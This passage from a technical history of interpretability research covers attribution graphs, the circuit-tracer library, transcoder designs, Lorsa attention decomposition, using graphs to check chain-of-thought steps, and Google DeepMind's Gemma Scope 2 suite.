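| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Without the capital step, Gemma outputs the name of the state. Without the Texas step, it still outputs a state capital, but it is New York's. These results fit the two-step account well and would be surprising if Gemma had only a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. Lin calls them strong evidence, though not proof.

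### How much the interventions establish

The outputs show that these features affect Gemma's answer, and that the features for the state and for "capital" do different jobs. Because the interventions were so strong, it is harder to conclude that Gemma normally reaches Austin through Texas. At −4 times its value, the Texas feature in the invented example would contribute −8 to the "say Austin" feature instead of 2, which would silence "say Austin" even if most of its usual input came from a shortcut. Setting the Texas features to zero would be a gentler test of how much Gemma depends on them. The Sacramento result also doesn't show that researchers need transcoders to find a California direction, because the Dallas experiments, unlike AxBench, don't compare features with directions computed from labelled text.

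Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Anthropic's usual procedure, constrained patching, holds the MLP outputs in the chosen layers at their altered values, so changes cannot spread through those layers. Lindsey and colleagues note that the effects on features inside that range must therefore match the graph's direct edges. They give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which the procedure does not fix in advance. They usually chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect for each group of features, and they kept the attention patterns frozen during the test.

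The broader checks gave mixed results. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in the real model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the replacement model's effects became badly wrong. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps, or for a short chain like the Dallas one, than for a long chain.

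### The release

Michael Hanna, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in the Anthropic Fellows program. Ameisen and Lindsey, who had led the March papers, mentored them. Lin and Tigges of Decode Research built the library into Neuronpedia. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic said it released the tools because understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities, and open tools would let more people study the models. Hanna wrote in *Fellowship Proposal* that he wanted to let people with modest resources find circuits in small models within minutes, because training the sparse components is expensive and sensitive to settings that researchers often document badly.

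Earlier open-source software covered parts of the work. SAELens trained autoencoders, Neuronpedia displayed features, and another library found circuits but needed a dataset of prompts and a measure of success. Circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. It draws the graph and opens it in Anthropic's viewer, where users can label and group nodes. They can then set chosen features to new values and generate text. In another of the library's demonstrations, Gemma 2 2B continued "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues reversed the features for Spanish, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

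The library does not train transcoders, so at launch its Gemma graphs relied on the set that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. Those transcoders had done worse than DeepMind expected. They are also per-layer transcoders, and these leave more of a graph unexplained. In one graph for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt with a CLT and 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest started from error nodes. Hanna and Piotrowski later trained CLTs for two of the supported models. The list has grown since, as the 2026 README for *circuit-tracer* shows:

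| Model | Transcoders | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer, from Gemma Scope; later CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million features | From the launch |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer; later a CLT | From the launch |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | By November 2025 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | CLT | By 2026 |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer | By 2026 |

A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it explains. The library therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads parts as needed, which lets Gemma 2 2B run on the free GPUs in Google Colab. Larger models need up to 40 GB of GPU memory.

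Neuronpedia lets visitors make graphs without writing code or supplying hardware. According to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), a visitor types a prompt and gets a graph with a shareable web address in a few seconds. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software or models. Visitors can open Anthropic's graphs for Haiku but cannot make new ones. At first the site made new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. In August 2025 it added Qwen3 4B, with prompts limited to 64 tokens and, at first, no steering. Long prompts are harder to process because every token adds active features. With 100 features per token, a 64-token prompt has 6,400, and a table of each feature's effect on every other has about 41 million entries. Doubling the prompt length quadruples the number of entries.

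The graphs also showed a problem with Neuronpedia's labels. Its main labelling method, adapted from OpenAI's in 2023, used the words on which a feature was active, but many features in later layers are better described by the word that comes next. The old method labelled one of them "citation numbers", even though the token after its strongest activation was always "8". Decode Research's new method, which also gives the labelling model those next tokens and the tokens that the feature promotes, labelled it "say 8". The new method also changed the label of feature 5943 at layer 21, which belongs to the "capital city" group in the Dallas graph, from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". Lin warns that it may miss patterns that extend over longer passages.

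### What the graphs leave out

Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that a head found the name because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" the last time. Researchers had worked out this mechanism years before with older methods.

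For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. The team had to search by hand for three features that mark correct answers, and could only guess how these features direct attention. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless". Even in the successful study of antonyms in three languages, one crucial interaction ran through attention and did not appear in the graph.

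The missing explanation of attention is difficult to add because each attention weight depends on two tokens, the one being updated and the one it might draw information from. If each token has 100 active features, a researcher would have 10,000 feature pairs to consider for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Anthropic published a method for handling attention later in 2025.

Error nodes can also make an explanation impossible. When the team gave Haiku a request for malware disguised by odd spelling and capital letters, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the team could not trace why Haiku refused. Safety researchers most want to understand unusual inputs like this, but transcoders trained on ordinary text work worst on them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists dependence on feature quality as a weakness of this kind of circuit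 tracing.

The graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can also matter. Haiku invents facts about a name when something suppresses its "can't answer" features, and inactive features have no node in the graph. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work when a researcher already has a hypothesis, but they lose some of the advantage of a method meant to work without one.

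The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Narrow features are one reason for grouping features by hand, and they make it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Each graph covers one token of one prompt. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs to explain how a model does a whole task, and that this may require faster ways to label and group features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) presents an automatic method that produced groups similar to those made by hand for the Dallas graph.

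## June 2025 to April 2026: how other groups extended and tested circuit tracing

At its release in May 2025, circuit-tracer could draw graphs for two small open-weight models. Over the next year, other groups rebuilt the method, trained new transcoders for it and extended it to attention. Some also tested whether the graphs reflect what a model computes, and found cases where they don't.

### The joint post of August 2025

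On August 6, 2025, Neuronpedia published *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint account of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had expressed doubts about transcoders five months earlier, was a core contributor. By then EleutherAI had written its own library for attribution graphs, Goodfire had built a version for internal use, and visitors to Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

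Some of what Anthropic had seen in Haiku recurred in much weaker models. Gemma 2 2B's graph for the Dallas prompt had both a route through Texas and a direct path to Austin, as Haiku's did. Researchers also used the method to find new mechanisms. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends, which matters for a fragment like "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" can be either the object of "changed" or the start of the next clause. When researchers altered those features, the model continued the fragment differently.

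In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be followed by a number above 11. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and they suppressed lower numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year was. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study led by Hanna had given a less fragmented account of the same behavior. Goodfire presents the result as support for the method, but cautions that a transcoder may break a computation into different parts than the model does.

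The joint post acknowledges that the behaviors found in small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. Haiku's most striking behavior, planning a rhyme before writing the line, has also been the hardest for outsiders to find.

### Rhymes in small models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's couplet prompt about a man who saw a carrot. Gemma finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing the features for "habit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme in Haiku but not in Gemma, so the study found no evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen, who had both worked on circuit-tracer, then looked for planning in the Qwen3 models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that they found a circuit for rhyming in the larger models but little planning.

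Model size does seem to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on rhyming couplets and compared a probe at the line break with probes at later positions. If a model settles on its rhyme at the line break, the probe there should do clearly better. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters and clear only for the largest model in each family. In Gemma 3, it grew steadily from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. These probes show that the information is present at the line break, but not whether the model uses it.

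Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated Anthropic's intervention with open transcoders on a single consumer GPU. In seven pairings of a small model with a CLT, he suppressed the features for one rhyme word and added those for another at each position in turn. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 combinations of a prompt and an added word, and in all 247 the effect depended on the position, as Anthropic had reported. But the position that worked was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model's output, rather than the line break. The intervention raised the new word's probability enough to change what the model would write in only two of the seven pairings.

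Jacopin's last test used no transcoder. He replaced all the model's activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme shifted in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference of about half a percentage point. The experiment could not detect effects below 1.4%. Jacopin calls the work a stress test rather than a reproduction, because he had no attribution graphs for these CLTs and chose features by their outputs. His models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about Haiku. The work does show that an intervention can work at only one position in a model that has no plan, which weakens that pattern as evidence of planning.

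### Eleven kinds of transcoder

Most of the joint post's technical work went into the transcoders. According to Lin, four teams divided up the training and benchmarking of eleven designs. This would not have been easy for any one team, mainly because a CLT's output weights take up so much memory. A CLT for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, needs 78 tables of output weights, one for each pairing of a layer it reads with a layer it writes to, while per-layer transcoders need 12. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the counts are 351 and 26.

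The teams compared designs by replacement score, the share of influence on the model's output that a graph traces to the prompt rather than to error nodes. They trained each design on 100 million tokens from GPT-2 small and scored it on 260 prompts.

| Design | What it changes | Result on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | Features write to their own layer and all later ones | Best scores overall |
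| Per-layer transcoder | Features write only to their own layer | Worse, though not dramatically |
| Per-layer with skip connection | Adds a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output | Copies the MLP more accurately, but the graphs mostly score no better |
| Incremental CLT | Features share the weights that write to a given layer | About equal to per-layer; close to a CLT if it also has a skip connection |

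On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip connection helped somewhat, but less than a CLT did. The teams suspect that the skip connection also carries forward errors from earlier layers.

Transcoders that imitated the model more closely did not always give a better graph. The teams further trained per-layer transcoders with skip connections so that the model with all of them in place would predict text more like the original. The gap between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705, and the teams abandoned this extra training. They also recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have and then pruning the rest, because training for very few features loses more of the computation.

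The teams had also begun to try a single quota of active features shared by all layers, so that busy layers could use more. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) later tested this over 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, the replacement score was 0.04 higher with the shared quota than with a fixed quota for each layer.

### What the groups gave back

The collaborators released CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer could load them. A two-part video course explained how to make and read a graph.

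EleutherAI contributed clt-training, a library for training CLTs on few GPUs. Storing the activations of all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama for a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes, so clt-training computes them during training. The training data therefore can't be shuffled token by token, as is usual. The teams found that this made training less stable but had little effect on the final transcoder. The library also reduces communication between GPUs by sending only the few active features. Google DeepMind described its own version for the JAX programming framework and reported a bug in one of JAX's functions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added another library for training CLTs and building graphs.

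In January 2026, circuit-tracer 0.3.1 removed the fixed list of supported models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it can now run any model from Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, provided the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. The update relies on nnsight, a tool from the research project NDIF for reading and changing a model's activations. The update does not include transcoders, so a user with a new model still has to find or train them.

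Other people have built on the graphs without training anything. Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, built Circuit-Motifs, which loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and looks for network motifs, small wiring patterns that biologists count in networks of genes. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) featured it among community projects in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. In one motif, the feed-forward loop, A affects B, and both affect C. The Dallas graph has this shape, because Dallas affects Texas and both affect Austin. Counting motifs needs no labels, so it avoids the slow work of reading and grouping features, but it doesn't show what the features mean. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping and produces supernodes that Neuronpedia can display.

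### Adding attention

The original graphs could not show why an attention head attended to a particular token. Later in 2025, Anthropic proposed a method in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, for tracing attention to pairs of features. The team used it to confirm several guesses from the Haiku study that they could not test before. Anthropic had also tried to replace attention layers with a more readable substitute, as transcoders do for MLPs, but reported that the results were "always somewhat messy" and moved to simpler experiments. At the time of the joint post, none of this worked on open models.

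OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, filled the gap for one of them. Its substitute is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed for a problem like the one that led to sparse autoencoders. An ordinary layer has few heads, and one head may do several unrelated jobs. Lorsa replaces the layer with thousands of heads, of which only a few are active on each token. Each head reads one number from every token it attends to and writes along one direction:

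$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(\mathbf{w}_v^h \cdot \mathbf{x}_j), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\,\mathbf{w}_o^h$$

Here **x**_j is the activation at token j, and A is the weight that head h gives to token j when it updates token i. The vector **w**_v determines what the head reads, and **w**_o is the direction it writes in, so a head's value z works much like the value of a feature. He and colleagues let groups of heads share the weights that determine which tokens they attend to, which reduces the parameter count. OpenMOSS recommends initializing the substitute with the original model's attention weights, so that it starts training close to the layer it imitates.

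With a Lorsa head, researchers can also ask why it attended where it did. Before normalization, the attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In the earlier prompt about Aunt Sally, the model reaches the second "Aunt" and has to look back at "Sally". With invented features and numbers, the score might break down like this:

| Feature at the second "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Values | Weight | Contribution |
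|---|---|---|---|---|
| This word is "Aunt" | The previous word was "Aunt" | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| This word is "Aunt" | First name | 2 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Family member | First name | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Most of the score comes from the pair in the top row. The head attends to "Sally" because that word followed the previous "Aunt". Anthropic's original graph could not show this reason. Neuronpedia lists the strongest pairs and each feature's total contribution, which is 3.4 for "this word is 'Aunt'".

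On February 12, 2026, according to its *Llamascopium* package page, OpenMOSS announced what it calls a complete replacement model, which uses both transcoders and Lorsa. By April, anyone could make attribution graphs with both components for Qwen3 1.7B in a browser. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows Lorsa heads as triangles beside the round transcoder nodes. Adding Lorsa helps explain attention, which transcoders alone do not, but it also replaces a second part of the model with an approximation that can be wrong.

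### Checking reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a use for attribution graphs that doesn't require anyone to read them. They tested whether the graph for a step in a model's written reasoning could reveal that the step was wrong.

They trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then had the model work through logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. A program marked the logic and arithmetic steps. Llama 3.3 70B marked the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its marks by hand.

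For each step, they used circuit-tracer's code to build and prune a graph, then summarized it with statistics such as the number of active features, their average and highest values, the layers they came from, how densely they were connected, and the model's confidence in its next token. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The AUROC figures below compare it with the best of ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

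| Test problems | Best rival | Trained on the same kind of problem | Trained on one other kind (better of two) | Trained on all three | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.652 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.905 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 | 0.706 | 80% |

The false-alarm results are for a classifier tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but errors look different in different kinds of problem. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best competing method, which needed no training.

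The classifier is also far from useful as an error detector, except in arithmetic. Of the logic steps, 0.2% were wrong. In 100,000 such steps, a setting that caught 190 of the 200 errors would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a scientific instrument.

Two details make the result harder to interpret. The first is that ordinary probes, the hardest baseline to beat in DeepMind's work, barely beat guessing on any of the tasks, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. The researchers trained them on activations averaged over a whole step, which may have diluted the signal, though they report that using only the last token was slightly worse. The second is that the shape of the graph mattered least. Removing the statistics on connections lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.925 to 0.909,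 while removing those on feature values and influence lowered it to 0.883. Much of the signal may therefore come from which features are active and how strongly, which researchers can measure without building a graph.

The most persuasive evidence is a case in which the researchers corrected an error by changing one feature. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the remaining 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to trace the error to feature 91814 in the last layer, which responds to multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and let the model try again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. Two selected examples don't show how often such corrections would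 work. The researchers also ran the analysis on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so some of the errors may come from the transcoders.

Meta released the labelled steps, the code and the transcoders. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Hanna and Zhao had since added support for this type of transcoder to circuit-tracer.

### Do the graphs match the model?

A classifier like Meta's can work even if the graphs misdescribe the model, as long as they misdescribe correct and incorrect steps differently. But a graph must describe the model accurately to explain it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a graph directly explains the substitute model, and applies to the original model only if both work in the same way. Matching outputs don't establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

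Kantamneni and colleagues had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues' joint post notes that attribution graphs of addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers, rather than a helix. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry, so a graph can be right about each sum and still not show how the model computes it.

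Anthropic had described a case where the true mechanism is known in a post on its Transformer Circuits Thread. A one-layer network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the list (1, −1, 2), the network uses three neurons. If that list appears repeatedly in the training data, a transcoder can instead learn a single feature that recognizes the whole list and outputs (1, 1, 2). This is just as accurate and uses fewer features, so the sparsity penalty favors it, even though the network never memorized the list.

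*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, describes another way CLTs can go wrong. It used a small network that computes logical functions in known steps. In a simplified version that illustrates the problem, layer 1 outputs 1 if inputs a and b are both 1. Layer 2 outputs 1 if layer 1's output and a third input, c, are both 1.

| Input (a, b, c) | Layer 1 output | Layer 2 output | Active features, faithful CLT | Active features, shortcut CLT |
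|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faithful CLT has one feature in each layer. The shortcut CLT has both features in layer 1. One detects a and b without c and writes layer 1's output. The other detects all three inputs and writes the outputs of both layers, which a CLT feature is allowed to do. Both versions are perfectly accurate, but the shortcut activates fewer features, so training favors it. Its graph would show one step from the inputs to the answer, where the network took two. Its replacement score, the measure on which CLTs did best in the joint benchmarks, would still be perfect because nothing is left over for error nodes.

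A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, because a feature in layer 1 cannot write to layer 2. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behavior in real language models. They describe the work as a one-week sprint, so the toy result is firmer than the evidence from real models. Hanna and Joshua Batson, a co-author of Anthropic's original papers, gave feedback on it. Commenters suggested judging a circuit by whether it still predicts the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange agreed that the test was worth trying on real models but thought it too weak, because two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

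In the Dallas example, the bias would push a CLT to leave out the step through Texas, not to add it, so finding that step in Haiku's graph is fairly good evidence that the model uses it. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT might show one even if the model always went through Texas.

Steering the original model remains the best check, since a substitute that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But when *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed CLT features one at a time, most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B made any difference. The study attributes this to redundancy, with other features making up for the missing one. A null result for one feature therefore can't show that a graph is wrong, so researchers have to steer whole groups of features, which they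 usually choose by hand.

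## December 2025 to April 2026: Gemma Scope 2 and releases from Anthropic and OpenAI

On December 19, 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a second and much larger suite of sparse autoencoders, for Gemma 3, the next generation of its open-weight models. Its interpretability team had cut back research on sparse autoencoders nine months earlier. By April 2026, Neuronpedia was also hosting tools for two projects that don't use autoencoders. Anthropic's Assistant Axis is a single direction in a model's activations that tracks how far a chatbot has moved from its usual character. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer is a small language model with so few connections that people can follow them by hand.

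### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes components for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The first Gemma Scope suite covered every layer of only two base models and offered little for chat models.

| Component | Layers | Gemma 3 sizes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders at three locations | Every layer | All | 16K and 262K |
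| Autoencoders at three locations | Four layers | All | 16K to 262K, and 1M for the residual stream |
| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | Every layer | All | 16K and 262K |
| Crosscoders | Four layers together | All | 65K to 1M |
| CLTs, with and without a skip connection | All layers together | 270M and 1B | 262K and 524K |

The four layers lie 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Google DeepMind labels its autoencoders "small", "medium" or "big" by the number of features they use per token. It recommends medium (30 to 60 features) but offers that setting only at these four layers. The *Gemma Scope 2* download page for the 4B chat model lists a folder for CLTs, although the team trained CLTs only for the two smallest model sizes.

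Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite. The team also trained more than 1 trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as Gemma 3 27B has. The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

The chat versions address a weakness of the first suite, whose few chat autoencoders were trained on ordinary documents in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, the team had the Gemma 3 chat models answer real user prompts from two public collections, then trained the base autoencoders further on the results. Smith and colleagues had recommended this kind of further training.

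### Matryoshka training and feature absorption

The first suite also suffered from feature absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some words. Suppose that "salt" and "sun" both have the activation (1, 0), where the first number marks a word starting with S, and that "snake" has (1, 1), where the second number marks a snake. In one dictionary, an S feature writes (1, 0) on all three words and a snake feature adds (0, 1) on "snake". In another, the snake feature writes (1, 1) and the S feature is inactive on "snake". Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the sparsity penalty favors the second because it activates one feature on "snake" instead of two.

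A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times. It uses only the first few features, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

Here **x̂**_m is the copy made from the first m features alone. In the example, the first group contains only the S feature and λ is 0.25.

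| Dictionary | Features used on the three words | Error with both features | Error with the S feature alone | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake feature absorbs S | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Separate features | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Matryoshka training encourages separate features, unlike ordinary training, which encourages absorption, because the S feature must do as well as it can on "snake" without help from later features. It also puts broad features near the start of the dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues found that early features in their autoencoders were active more often than later ones. They did not test the new suite for absorption, so the evidence that the design reduces it comes from earlier work such as SAEBench. They list as an open problem whether the design also helps with features that split as the dictionary grows.

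The team added a separate penalty for features active on very many tokens, which had been hard to interpret in the first suite. No feature in the new residual stream autoencoders is active on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU's developers had worried that removing such features might reduce accuracy, and McDougall and colleagues do not report how much it did.

They also changed how they control the number of active features. Instead of charging a fixed λ for each one, the new penalty depends on the distance from a chosen target L*:

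$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0 - L^*\right)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is the same for 40 features as for 60, and four times as large for 70. The team can therefore set the number of features it wants instead of trying different values of λ until it gets that number.

### Skip connections and crosscoders

The first suite's transcoders reproduced Gemma 2's MLP layers less well than the team had hoped. Part of what an MLP does may be close to linear, meaning that some of its output is just a fixed transformation of its input. An ordinary transcoder has to spend features on that part. A skip-transcoder handles it with a separate table of weights, W_skip:

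$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x}$$

With skip connections, the features can specialize in what the MLP adds. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved accuracy at a given number of features, for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls them "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs.

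There is less evidence that skip connections improve the graphs. McDougall and colleagues drew graphs for the Gemma 3 1B chat model on one prompt, about an invented National Data Authority. With skip connections, fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence on the output. But the joint benchmarks of August 2025, which used 260 prompts, had mostly found no such gain on GPT-2 small.

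Crosscoders address a different problem. When a team trains a separate autoencoder for each layer, a concept that persists through the model gets a new feature at every layer, and nothing links them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. In DeepMind's version, each feature reads from one of the four selected layers and helps reconstruct the residual stream there and at any later one:

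$$\mathbf{f}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^{\ell'}$$

This is nearly the equation for a CLT, but a CLT predicts the MLP outputs, while a crosscoder reconstructs the residual stream. A feature that starts at the first selected layer can represent a concept at all four. DeepMind calls the design weakly causal because a feature can't use a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

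A crosscoder with only four layers needs ten tables of output weights, while a CLT on the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B needs 351. This growth in the number of tables with the number of layers helps explain why the suite has no CLTs for larger models. To save more time, the team started its multi-layer components from finished single-layer ones. It went through the layers in order and took the first features of each Matryoshka dictionary. Whenever it chose a feature, it excluded the most similar ones in later layers to avoid filling the new dictionary with copies of the same concept. Many of the starting features changed fairly little during training.

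Researchers working with the 270M and 1B models get both CLTs and per-layer transcoders, so they can check whether a CLT graph skips a step that the per-layer graph shows. CLTs have been found to skip steps this way in small artificial networks.

### What the evaluation shows

McDougall and colleagues published most of their results as curves, which show the same patterns as those for the first Gemma Scope suite. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions most, and reconstructions improved with wider dictionaries and more active features.

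The team used a language model instead of human raters to check whether the features were interpretable. The model read passages where a feature was active and passages where it was not, then wrote a description of the feature. It used that description to sort a shuffled set of passages. Features that were active less often scored slightly better, and dictionary size made little difference. If the test passages where the feature should be inactive are unrelated text, an overly broad description could still pass, as it could with OpenAI's earlier scoring.

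### Why DeepMind released it anyway

In its announcement to other researchers, the team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the suite would still be useful. McDougall and colleagues write that the quality of outside research with the first suite had encouraged them, and that they wanted to support the growing work on circuits that span layers. They were still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in using autoencoders to debug strange model behavior, but less interested in inventing new autoencoder designs. In their list of open problems, they ask researchers to look for practical tasks on which autoencoders can be compared with simple baselines, because this kind of comparison had led the team to change its research priorities.

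Making another suite is consistent with the March 2025 decision to do less basic research on autoencoders. It probably took less research effort than the first suite, since McDougall did most of the work and adapted the existing training code, though it took far more storage.

Google DeepMind is more optimistic in its public announcement, where it presents the suite as a way to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. To show why large models matter, it cites a 27B model that helped find a possible cancer therapy pathway, but notes that Gemma Scope 2 was not trained on that model.

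Neuronpedia hosts labels and example texts for the suite. In late January 2026, Chanin and colleagues counted more than 64 million features across the ten models, though they were still uploading some of the data. Google DeepMind's demonstration on the site, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model.

### Outside work in 2026

Several of the first outside studies used Gemma Scope 2 to test autoencoders themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether a feature's label still holds when text changes language, script or wording. The researchers chose the suite in order to audit tools that people use. They analyzed every layer of Gemma 3 27B, and the overall pattern held in the 12B and 1B models and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in sets of features, uses the suite for all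 the figures in its main text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-examines the accuracy of released suites, including Gemma Scope 2.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) looks for the features a model uses to write to, read from and manage an agent's memory. The researchers first worked with Qwen3, then repeated the experiments on two Gemma 3 chat models using DeepMind's 16K transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. They compared the effects of removing the features they had traced and removing random features from the same layers.

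| Memory operation | Gap in Gemma 3 1B | Gap in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Read | 0.05 | 0.33 |

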